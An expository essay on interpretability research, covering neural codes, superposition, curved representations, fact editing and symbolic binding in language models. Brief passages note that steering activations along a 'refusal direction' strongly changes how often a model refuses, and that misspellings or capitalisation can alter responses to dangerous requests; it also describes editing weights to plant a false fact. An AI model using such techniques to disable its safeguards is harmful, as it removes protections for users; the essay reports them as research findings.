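Harvey (1992), in *Untimed and Misrepresented*, made a related criticism of connectionism, the study of minds through artificial neural networks. He thought connectionists had unknowingly kept the computer metaphor by treating time only as an order of steps, though they often saw their work as an alternative to symbols and programs. Most of their networks either delayed every signal by exactly one unit of time or updated one randomly chosen node at a time. Harvey wanted researchers to study networks with loops and a different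 delay on each connection, where the exact timing of signals affects the network's behaviour.

His description fits a transformer well. A slow chip takes longer to compute each layer than a fast one but produces the same answer, apart from rounding. Because speed doesn't affect the result, a transformer is a doubtful model of any brain process that depends on exact timing, but the computer metaphor describes it more accurately.

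Harvey's other argument concerns the word "representation". Crooking a finger means "come here" between people who share that convention, and in Turkey a quite different hand movement means the same thing. So when someone calls P a representation of R, Harvey asks who uses P and to whom it represents R. A network contains no people, so an observer has to divide it into parts that can count as sender and receiver. Because there are usually many ways to do this and little reason to prefer one, Harvey concludes that a network has internal representations only relative to a division that some observer has proposed.

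In a transformer, researchers can test whether one component sends information to another. Suppose an attention head in layer 5 writes a signal that the subject is plural into the residual stream, and an MLP in layer 9 responds by raising the score of "are". If patching the head's output changes what the MLP does, and blocking the path between them removes the effect, the head is a sender and the MLP is a receiver. The observer chooses how to divide the network into components, but the experiment determines whether they have these roles.

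Harvey is still right that a network can be divided in other ways, such as into whole layers or single neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this is normal in science. Biologists study cells, organs and organisms without asking which is the one true division, and the best way to divide a network may depend on whether the aim is to control its outputs or to understand how it handles new cases.

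### Three objections to neural codes

Neuroscientists often say that nerve cell activity "encodes" things in the world. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) raises three objections to this usage.

First, the code depends on the experiment. A neuron's firing rate may correspond to the angle of a bar on a screen when everything else is held fixed. But the rate also changes with the bar's contrast and position, so outside the experiment the rate alone does not determine the angle.

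The second problem is that even a perfect match between the bar and the firing is useful only to someone who can observe both. The experimenter can, but the brain has only the firing, so it could not tell from that activity alone whether something else had caused it.

The third objection is that talk of neural codes treats a snapshot of the brain's activity as if it were a product of that activity. In the online essay series *What is computational neuroscience?*, Brette compares neural codes with the genetic code, which relates triplets of nucleotides to amino acids. Both are molecules that last long enough for other processes to act on them. But a spike, a neuron's brief electrical pulse, is an event, and a spike count is a measurement over a period the experimenter chose.

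This third objection does not apply to a language model, because an activation is a number that the hardware computes once and keeps for later operations to read. Brette himself exempts artificial neural networks, which he calls algorithmic. He compares an algorithm to a row of dominoes, which fall one after another, and the brain to a tent, in which every part pulls on the others at once.

The second objection applies only in part. A language model has access only to tokens, not to dogs, and the label "plural" is the researcher's. But no part of the network has to interpret what an activation stands for. Training adjusts the weights that produce a direction together with the weights that respond to it, to reduce the same loss, so the response comes to suit whatever the direction registers. Researchers can check this far more easily in a network than neuroscientists can in a brain, because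 they can set any activation to any value. If replacing an activation with one saved from a singular sentence changes "are" to "is", then the difference between the two activations affects the network's own computation as well as the observer's description of it.

The first objection applies to networks almost unchanged. Someone who labels a direction after studying a set of sentences knows only what it matches in similar sentences. Williams and colleagues describe a case in which this went wrong. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false from a model's activations, and described the result as extracting the model's belief. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes did not generalise well to other kinds of statement. They added that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if it also drives suitable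 behaviour. Marks and Tegmark responded in 2024 with new sets of statements and with interventions on the activations. In 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for belief-like states, which a network can meet to varying degrees.

The commentary *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019) supported Brette with a different argument, that the idea of coding is an insufficient guide to building systems that pursue goals in a changing environment. This is advice about design, and it does not settle whether the networks engineers have since trained contain codes, which only experiments can decide.

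### Information that is present and information that is used

For decades, brain researchers have faced the same gap between carrying information and using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across large parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how people then categorised the object. Similarly, studies in 2021 found that language networks encoded grammatical properties their task did not require, and that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the networks' behaviour depended on the property.

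Sutter and colleagues showed that even a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information in its input, so it is not very surprising to find information that a network does not use. A failed probe can also mislead, because the network may encode the property in a form that the probe cannot detect.

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state, from its content, what that state is about. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" for both. Whether a network stores information in separate places is a question about vehicles, and two networks could represent the same contents while storing them very differently.

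### Distributed codes

The simplest arrangement would be one unit for each content, with the first unit for "plural" and the second for "past tense". In a distributed code, each content corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Take two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other:

plural = (0.6, 0.8)

past = (0.8, −0.6)

To store "plural" at strength 2 and "past" at strength 1, the network adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, −0.6) and gets (2, 1). A later layer recovers each strength exactly by multiplying this vector by the relevant direction, entry by entry, and adding the products. For "plural" this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and for "past" it gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.

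Changing a single unit would disturb both contents, as in the earlier network with axes tilted by 20 degrees. Subtracting the "past" direction gives (1.2, 1.6), which leaves "plural" at 2 and "past" at 0. The two contents have separate places, which are directions rather than units. So far the code is an ordinary pair of memory cells described along tilted axes.

How much individual units matter depends on the part of the network. According to Barez and colleagues, nothing in the residual stream singles out one entry of the vector, so a feature may lie along any direction. Inside an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which sets single neurons apart from other directions, and some neurons do correspond to one recognisable thing. Brains seem to have distributed codes too. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which the details of a task could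 still be decoded after researchers excluded every neuron that responded selectively to them.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition goes further than a tilted pair of cells, because it packs in more features than there are dimensions. With three features and two dimensions, the best that one can do is to spread the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

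Each direction multiplied with itself gives 1, and multiplied with either of the others gives −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference. The function that sets negative entries to zero, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, removes them and leaves the correct answer (1, 0, 0). Other combinations turn out less well:

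| Strengths stored | Vector | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at equal strength, each is recovered at half strength. If one is much weaker than the other, the weaker one disappears. When all three are equally active, they cancel completely and no later layer can detect them.

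In a memory with addresses, three cells can hold any three numbers, and what the machine reads at address 20 does not depend on what it has written at 21. When a network stores features in superposition, whether one feature can be read back correctly depends on which others are present. Superposition is useful only if few features are active at once. Language largely meets this condition, because any one sentence leaves out most of the things a text could mention.

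More dimensions make the interference much weaker. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with another direction partly cancel, so they typically change the reading along that direction by about √100 × 0.01, or 0.1. A network can still function with errors of that size, so a vector with 10,000 entries could represent far more than 10,000 features.

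Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. It would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Lecomte and others showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Sparse dictionaries can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not show that a model uses it. Superposition concerns only features that share a single vector. A transformer has a separate residual stream for each token, which may help with binding, the task of keeping track of which item fills which role.

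### Directions, circles and curves

There is good evidence that networks encode at least some things along directions. In 2024, Arditi and others took a model's average activation on requests it refuses and subtracted its average on matched requests it answers. The difference is a direction, and changing the activations along it strongly affects how often the model refuses. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still count such results, successful linear probes, and the features from sparse dictionaries as support for the modest claim that some concepts correspond to directions. They add that the way to construct a refusal direction, and what it means, can differ between models.

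Not every concept works this way, and some are represented as circles. Engels and others (2025) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which suits a quantity that repeats. Seven days spaced evenly around a circle are about 51 degrees apart, so "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees, whether from Monday to Wednesday or from Saturday to Monday. On a straight line, getting from Saturday to Monday would need a special rule.

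The most detailed account of a curved representation is Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigates how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, and must infer the width from earlier lines. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Counting the space before the word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a line break there.

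To do this, the model has to keep a count of the characters in the line. A linear probe recovers the count from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve rather than lying along a single direction. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. A sparse dictionary broke the curve into ten overlapping features. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges grew wider as the counts rose. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that fire at particular locations.

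The model uses this curve. When the researchers deleted the dimensions that hold it, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. When they changed only those six dimensions in the "aluminum" example, replacing their values with the average for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line.

A single direction would work badly for this purpose. To keep 150 counts distinguishable, the model would need either very large activations for the high counts or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but require 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions is a compromise that gives all the vectors similar lengths and keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart. However, it causes the kind of interference seen in the 120-degree example. Counts some distance apart have negative overlap,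 and counts further apart have positive overlap again.

A curve also lets the model compare two quantities by rotation. Line widths have their own curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other until each character count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the best match between the curves has a cosine similarity of about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Afterward, the best match is close to 1, so the head responds strongly when the line is almost full. One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, and the model combines several heads with different offsets. Near the end of the network, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

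The count is distributed across several units and directions, and several components produce it together. The five most important heads in the first layer together estimate it with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers raise this to 0.97. Yet the count is confined to six dimensions of the activation space, where an experimenter can replace it. Other features might in principle share those dimensions, but Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the model tracks the count almost all the time, which leaves little room for anything else. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment directly, since Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Researchers have found similar curves elsewhere, for colours arranged by hue, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century.

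### What a dictionary of features leaves uncertain

The ten counting features show why it is a mistake to treat the entries of a sparse dictionary as memory cells. The features describe the curve well, but a smooth curve has no natural division into ten pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call the result a "complexity tax" because the dictionary turns one simple shape into many interacting parts. They could see the shape because they already knew which quantity to look for. But for most concepts, nobody knows how to order the examples along a curve.

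Because dictionaries are trained to use few features at a time, a specific feature can also activate in place of a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of it. Anyone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would miss some. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several. A feature for "bank" can split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is helpful, or into several for the bare word in different contexts, which is less helpful.

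Dictionaries are also unstable. When researchers train two of them on the same activations and change only the random starting values, often fewer than half of the features match. If each feature were a physical memory cell in a computer, both dictionaries should find the same ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which the individual features varied but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Similarly, in the character count, the six-dimensional region seems a more secure finding than the exact choice of ten features.

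Williams and colleagues think that some of the worry about splitting comes from assuming that a network has one correct list of features. If a coarse dictionary and a fine one both predict what happens under intervention, they may describe the network at different levels. This is a reasonable answer to splitting, but it does not help with a feature that fails to respond to "short", because there the dictionary is wrong at any level of description.

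### Facts traced to particular layers

The findings that look most like storage at an address concern facts. If one leaves out constant terms, the original kind of MLP computes

MLP(h) = Σᵢ max(0, kᵢ · h) vᵢ

where kᵢ is a row of its first table of weights and vᵢ is the matching column of its second. When the vector h resembles kᵢ, the product is large and the MLP adds a good deal of vᵢ to the stream. Geva and others proposed in 2021 that these layers work as memories, with each kᵢ as a key and each vᵢ as the value stored under it. An address picks out one cell regardless of what the cell contains. Here many keys match to some extent, and the output is a blend of their values.

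In 2022, Meng and others looked for where a model retrieves particular facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The model first completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". In a second run, random noise in the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" stops the model from producing "Paris", and the researchers restore one activation at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers had a strong effect, especially at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and others then altered the weights of one of these MLPs so that the model placed the tower in Rome.

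The simplest edit of this kind shows how the storage differs from a list of cells. Let W be the second table of weights in the MLP, k the pattern of activity that "Eiffel Tower" produces just before it, and v the new output that leads to "Rome". The edited table is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

This gives exactly v for the pattern k. For any other pattern q, the output shifts by the change in k's output multiplied by (k · q)/(k · k). A pattern at right angles to k is unaffected, but if the ratio is 0.2, a fifth of the change is also added to the output for any input that produces q. Writing a new number at address 20 in a computer's memory leaves the other addresses unchanged. Practical methods choose the weight change to limit these side effects. AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts it to directions that preserve the outputs for a chosen set of other facts.

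A successful edit does not prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase and others reported in 2023 that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layers were best to edit. Editing one layer can override an answer that the network retrieves elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add that the same information may pass through several components, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

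Brain research also shows that disabling a part can overstate what that part contributes. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch's brain where silencing the region for a moment disrupts the bird's song at once, but permanent damage disrupts it only temporarily. The momentary silencing exaggerated the region's role because it also disturbed other circuits that normally receive signals from the region. Removing one layer from a network for a single forward pass can mislead in the same way, since later layers may fail only because their input is abnormal.

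## Symbols, variables and pointers

When a program in the small adding machine copies the 7 to another address, the copy is still a 7. A program can also store the number 20 as a pointer, an item that gives the address of another item. These two abilities let a computer combine symbols freely. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that minds must combine symbols too, and that neural networks could not explain how.

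### The systematicity argument

In 1975 Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language, usually called the language of thought or "mentalese". On this view, the thought that John loves Mary contains symbols for John, Mary and loving, arranged in a definite way like the words in a sentence. In 1988 he and Pylyshyn used the idea to criticize the neural networks of the time.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
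2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. A mind that can build one of the thoughts can therefore build the other.
4. A network that merely associates whole thoughts with one another has no such parts. It could have one of the two thoughts and lack the other.
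5. So a network without structured symbols does not explain systematicity. A network that has them only implements a symbol system, as transistors implement a word processor, and the symbol system is then the real theory of the mind.

According to step 5, a network that isn't systematic is a poor model of thought, and one that is systematic only implements a symbol system. Some critics replied that people are less systematic than step 1 claims. Others tried to build networks that were systematic without being symbol systems.

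### Roles and fillers in one matrix

The best-known attempt is the tensor product, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out in 1990. It solves the problem of binding, which here means assigning John and Mary to the roles of lover and loved one. Suppose a network represents John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1). If it only adds the two vectors, it gets (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

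Smolensky's solution gives each role a vector as well, say (0.6, 0.8) for the lover and (0.8, −0.6) for the loved one. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of the filler by every entry of the role, which gives a small matrix. John as the lover gives a first row of 0.6 and 0.8 and a second row of 1.2 and 1.6. Mary as the loved one gives 2.4 and −1.8, then 0.8 and −0.6. The sum of the two matrices represents the whole sentence:

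| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3, −1 | 2.6, 1.8 |
| Second row | 2, 1 | 2.2, −0.4 |

The sentences now differ. To find out who the lover is, the network multiplies each row by the lover's role vector, entry by entry, and adds the products. For "John loves Mary" this gives

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), which is John. The same operation on the other matrix gives (3, 1), which is Mary.

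No entry of the matrix is a symbol for John. The 3 in the corner, for example, is the sum of 0.6 from John and 2.4 from Mary. As with the directions for "plural" and "past", tilting the roles does no harm, but overlap between them would. If they overlapped by 0.2, asking for the lover would return John plus a fifth of Mary, or (1.6, 2.2), which is the same kind of interference that superposition causes. The matrices also grow quickly. If fillers have 1,000 entries and roles have 10, "John loves Mary" needs 10,000 numbers, and using that whole sentence as a filler in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary" needs 100,000.

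Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in 1990. They argued that the word "John" can have effects of its own in a sentence because it is physically present whenever the sentence is. A mathematician can extract John from the matrix, but they held that John isn't actually present there and so cannot cause anything. They also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic. A network that uses tensor products can represent one sentence without being able to represent the other, and Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an architecture that guaranteed systematicity.

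The objection about causes is weak for modern networks. Any attention head or MLP can extract John with one multiplication by a fixed vector, so a later component can respond to "John as the lover" even though no separate symbol exists. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular network does respond this way. The other objection is stronger, because a trained network may or may not learn to be systematic.

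### Systematic behaviour from networks

Large language models have changed the evidence for step 4. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that these models now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols. The models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data, as when one writes a proof, in the style of Shakespeare, that there are infinitely many primes. Even for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 67 per cent of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data had.

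Networks with modern architectures still failed to generalise systematically after ordinary training, even on perfectly systematic data. Scale helped, and so did meta-learning, in which a network practises on a long series of small tasks that each require it to extend a few examples to new combinations. Networks trained this way also reproduce human mistakes better than purely symbolic models do, because people often use shortcuts instead of following a rule.

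Griffiths and colleagues explain the role of symbols using a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. The computational level describes the problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations it uses to solve it. On their view, grammar and logic describe the problem well, while networks increasingly explain how minds approximate the solution. Systematic behaviour is therefore no longer good evidence that the steps use symbols.

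A misspelling or a change of capital letters can still alter how a model responds to a dangerous request, and image generators sometimes give a property to the wrong object, which is a failure of binding. Language models also learn from trillions of words, whereas a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million. And because the training data are largely language, computer code and mathematics, a network might behave systematically because it has built its own symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues leave this possibility open and expect the truth to lie somewhere between symbol systems and something quite unlike them. Their argument removes a reason to believe in symbols but is not evidence that symbols are absent.

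### Architecture as a level of its own

The other half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is the charge that a successful network "merely implements" a symbol system. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, replies that this charge leaves out the architecture, the level between algorithm and hardware. A machine whose task is multiplication might use an algorithm that computes partial products and adds them. The algorithm runs on an architecture of processor and memory, which is made of microchips. Different technologies can build the same architecture, but a collection of parts without logic gates is not a stored-program computer. The hardware therefore limits the possible architectures, and the architecture limits the possible algorithms. So facts about neurons bear directly on whether a mind uses symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to set them aside as mere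 implementation.

Piccinini holds that the classical language of thought needs digital symbols. A digit is a state that belongs to one of a limited number of types, which the system can reliably tell apart, and that can stand in a definite order with other digits. He argues that the brain's architecture does not provide such symbols, although he accepts that some brain states resemble language in structure. He also finds a gap in step 4. Even if one kind of network cannot explain systematicity, another kind might, so the brain need not use classical symbols. He points to language models, which have continuously varying states and handle language far better than programs built from classical symbols ever did.

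Two readers of Piccinini's draft made nearly the same objection, that the brain's messy, graded activity might be organised so that, at a higher level, it behaves exactly like a processor of discrete symbols. One architecture can implement another, as when a modern computer runs a program that imitates an older machine. Piccinini answers that such a virtual machine consists of instructions and data in a digital memory, with addresses to find them and a processor to carry them out. The readers are therefore assuming the architecture that is in dispute.

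This is a fair answer to the comparison with virtual machines, but the objection requires only that continuous states fall into groups that follow one another by the rules of a symbol system. The hand-built network for the two-pairs task met this condition for a simple algorithm, without stored instructions or addresses. A trained network could in principle do the same for symbols, so the useful test is to look for states that behave like variables or pointers and measure how discrete they are.

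### Binding identifiers

In 2023, researchers found an early sign of such states. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models keep track of pairs in short texts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok." Their proposal was that the model attaches a matching label to the two members of each pair. In simplified form, the activations are

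at "Alice": f(Alice) + a₁, at "Paris": g(Paris) + b₁

at "Bob": f(Bob) + a₂, at "Bangkok": g(Bangkok) + b₂

where f and g encode the words themselves, and the shared number 1 or 2 marks which items belong together. A tensor product would multiply each word by a role such as "resident". Here the model adds an arbitrary tag, which means only "same pair".

Under this proposal, if a researcher replaces the activation at "Alice" with the one for another name that came first in another text, the model should associate the new name with Paris. Swapping the positions of the activations for "Alice" and "Bob" should leave the answers unchanged, because each label moves with its activation. Feng and Steinhardt confirmed both predictions. They found the labels in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model, and could transfer labels from one task to another. But the labels form a continuous space,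 so a vector halfway between two of them is a possible state of the network, whereas no memory address lies halfway between 20 and 21.

### Storing a reference and following it

A label shows that the model has bound two items, but not how it later retrieves one of them. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this retrieval from end to end, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container and might or might not see what the other does. A shortened example is: "Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

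The proposed mechanism, a "lookback", begins with marks that record order. Bob, the bottle and the beer each receive a mark for "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each receive one for "second". The residual stream at "coffee" then holds copies of the marks for Carla and the cup, which serve as an address, alongside a payload, the mark for "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their marks are also copied to the last token, where they serve as a pointer. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses, finds the match at "coffee", and retrieves the payload. The "second drink" mark then serves as the pointer for another lookup, which retrieves the word "coffee".

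To test this, the researchers ran the model on another story in which Carla came first and had tea, so the right answer was "tea". They then copied the activation at the last token of this run into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the model had already retrieved the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense only if the copied vector carried the reference "first drink", which the model then followed in the original story, where the first drink is beer.

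A variation adds a sentence stating that one character can see the other. Replacing only the activations of that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those of the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, changing the answer required both replacements. One would expect this if the model has by then made separate copies of a reference, because replacing only one leaves the address and pointer mismatched. Prakash and colleagues offer only initial evidence that the model retrieves the mark of the observed character this way.

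The "beer" result is the clearest evidence so far that a language model separates a reference from the thing it refers to. However, it comes only from stories with two characters and two drinks, and only from cases where the model answered correctly. With just two positions to distinguish, a precise address and a rough marker for "earlier" or "later" would give the same results.

### A network that learns to follow variables

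Pretrained models offer no view of how such a mechanism arises. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer from scratch, with 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 assignments and a final query. In the sequence

b = 8, q = b, z = q, #z:

the right answer is 8, which takes three steps to find. The programs needed up to four steps and contained other chains of assignments as distractions.

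Training went through three phases. At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent when it learned the shortcut of giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. Long chains tend to start on those lines, so the shortcut often works. Much later in training, accuracy rose again and passed 99.9 per cent for chains of every length.

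Wu and colleagues followed the value through the trained network by changing the 8 to another digit and patching activations one place at a time. The information moved from the "8" to the "b" in the second assignment, then to the "q" in the third, and reached the query near the end. Each step used later layers than the one before. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network seems to reuse the same format. In a separate test, the researchers looked for the parts of the residual stream that hold values and the parts that hold variable names. Swapping only the 10 dimensions for values had the intended effect in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping the 26 dimensions for names did so in 87 per cent.

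Wu and colleagues conclude that the network uses its residual stream as an addressable memory. It keeps names and values separate and connects them correctly in new programs. But an ordinary program would start at z and follow the references back to 8. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the assignments have to pass values forward before the query can influence the computation. Each step also uses layers, which limits how long a chain one forward pass can follow, while a computer can repeat the same instruction as many times as needed.

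The network kept the shortcut throughout training. When the answer is on the first line, the finished network still moves it directly to the end in the earliest layers, and it uses the general method only where the shortcut would fail. For some four-step programs, the researchers could not trace the value past the second assignment, although the network answers correctly, so their account of the general method is incomplete for the longest chains.

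### Variables that stand for any word

In algebra, x can stand for any number. In 1999, psychologists tested seven-month-old infants for a comparable ability with words. In their task, sequences follow the pattern ABA, as in "cat sun cat", or ABB, as in "cat sun sun", and the test sequences use new words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two complete examples made of random tokens and the start of a third. The model completed the pattern correctly 95 per cent of the time.

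They found three groups of attention heads at work, in this order:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the tokens within an example. In "cat sun cat", the last token matches the first, and the head passes on the position of the match without passing on the word "cat". The result is a state that means "A".
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, look at the earlier examples and predict whether an A or a B comes next.
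- *Retrieval heads*, in late layers, find the word that fills the predicted role in the unfinished example.

The key experiment compared an ABA example with an ABB example that ended in the same word, such as "cat sun cat" and "sun cat cat". The final "cat" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying activations between the two changed the model's answer in the way a change of role should, and the word alone could not explain this. The outputs of the early heads were also similar when the roles matched, regardless of the words.

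These results fit the idea of a variable well, but they don't show that a transformer must develop one, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin would have asked for. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained many small networks on the same kind of task to find out when variables appear. To measure this, they subtracted the average activation for role A at the third token, added the average for role B, and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule would give.

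| Training data | Answers that flip |
|---|---|
| 200 different examples | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more examples | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more different tokens | close to 100% |

The networks in the third row solved new problems of the kind they had trained on, yet hardly used a variable. Li and Webb trained such networks so that each token appeared in only one role. These networks failed when the tokens changed roles, like a person who understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Networks with larger vocabularies passed this test. Some networks with small vocabularies also developed variables when training continued long after they had mastered the task.

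Architecture mattered much less. Transformers without features that seem suited to symbols, such as separate queries, keys and values, still scored between about 90 and 100 per cent, and the same signs of a variable appeared in plain MLPs. These networks therefore acquire systematicity from varied data, so Fodor and McLaughlin were right that the architecture does not guarantee it. Their demand for a guarantee now looks less reasonable, because varied experience may be enough to explain why a system is systematic. The MLPs also show that a variable need not involve a pointer, since they have no attention with which to look back at an earlier token. Even the small transformers developed only part of the scheme that Yang and colleagues found in Llama. They had the early heads, but selected the answer by rotating the activations, without the other two kinds of head.

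### Where the pointers blur

The lookback experiments suggested that models find a bound item by its place in the order of mention. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this with up to 20 groups of items instead of two or three, and corrected it. Geiger also co-wrote the lookback study.

They used pairs of texts that separate three ways of finding an answer. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activation at the last token of the other text into the run on the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. What the model then says depends on what the activation contains:

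| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second group" | jam |
| Lexical | "the group with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" itself | pie |

The positional mechanism dominated when the relevant group was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the rest came from groups near the right one. The other two mechanisms, which are more precise because each picks out a single group, had more influence there.

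A reflexive pointer to "pie" differs from the word "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with a second text in which Ann loves cod, a word absent from the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So at the earlier layer the activation holds a reference that the model must still look up, and the lookup finds nothing in the original text. The model relies on this mechanism most when the answer precedes the clue, as in "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea". Since "tea" comes after "Tim", the stream at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and the model cannot find Tim by searching for a name with tea attached.

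They then combined the mechanisms in one formula. If P, L and R are the groups to which the three references point, the score for group i is

score(i) = w × N(i; P, σ²) + (a_L if i = L) + (b_R if i = R)

where N is a bell curve around P whose width σ depends on where P lies in the list, and w, a_L and b_R are weights that the researchers fit to the data. For a model with 2 billion weights, this formula reproduced the probabilities of the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula with one exact positional pointer reached 0.44, less than the 0.5 that one gets by giving every group the same probability. The same general pattern appeared in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion weights.

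In one respect, these references are pointers in the computer's sense. The model stores a state that is useful only because it leads to another state, and when a researcher moves the reference to a new text, the model retrieves whatever is there. The "beer" and "cod" experiments are hard to explain otherwise. But a computer's pointer leads to exactly one cell, while an attention head can mix information from several places. Suppose a head looks for the tenth group and gives the ninth, tenth and eleventh scores of 2, 3 and 2. After the softmax, their weights are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, so about two fifths of what it retrieves comes from the wrong groups. Piccinini defines digits as states that the system can reliably tell apart. Positional references come close to meeting this definition when there are two or three groups, but they do not meet it when there are 20.

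Reliability also falls with distance. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. They suggest this may help explain why language models often fail to use material in the middle of a long text.

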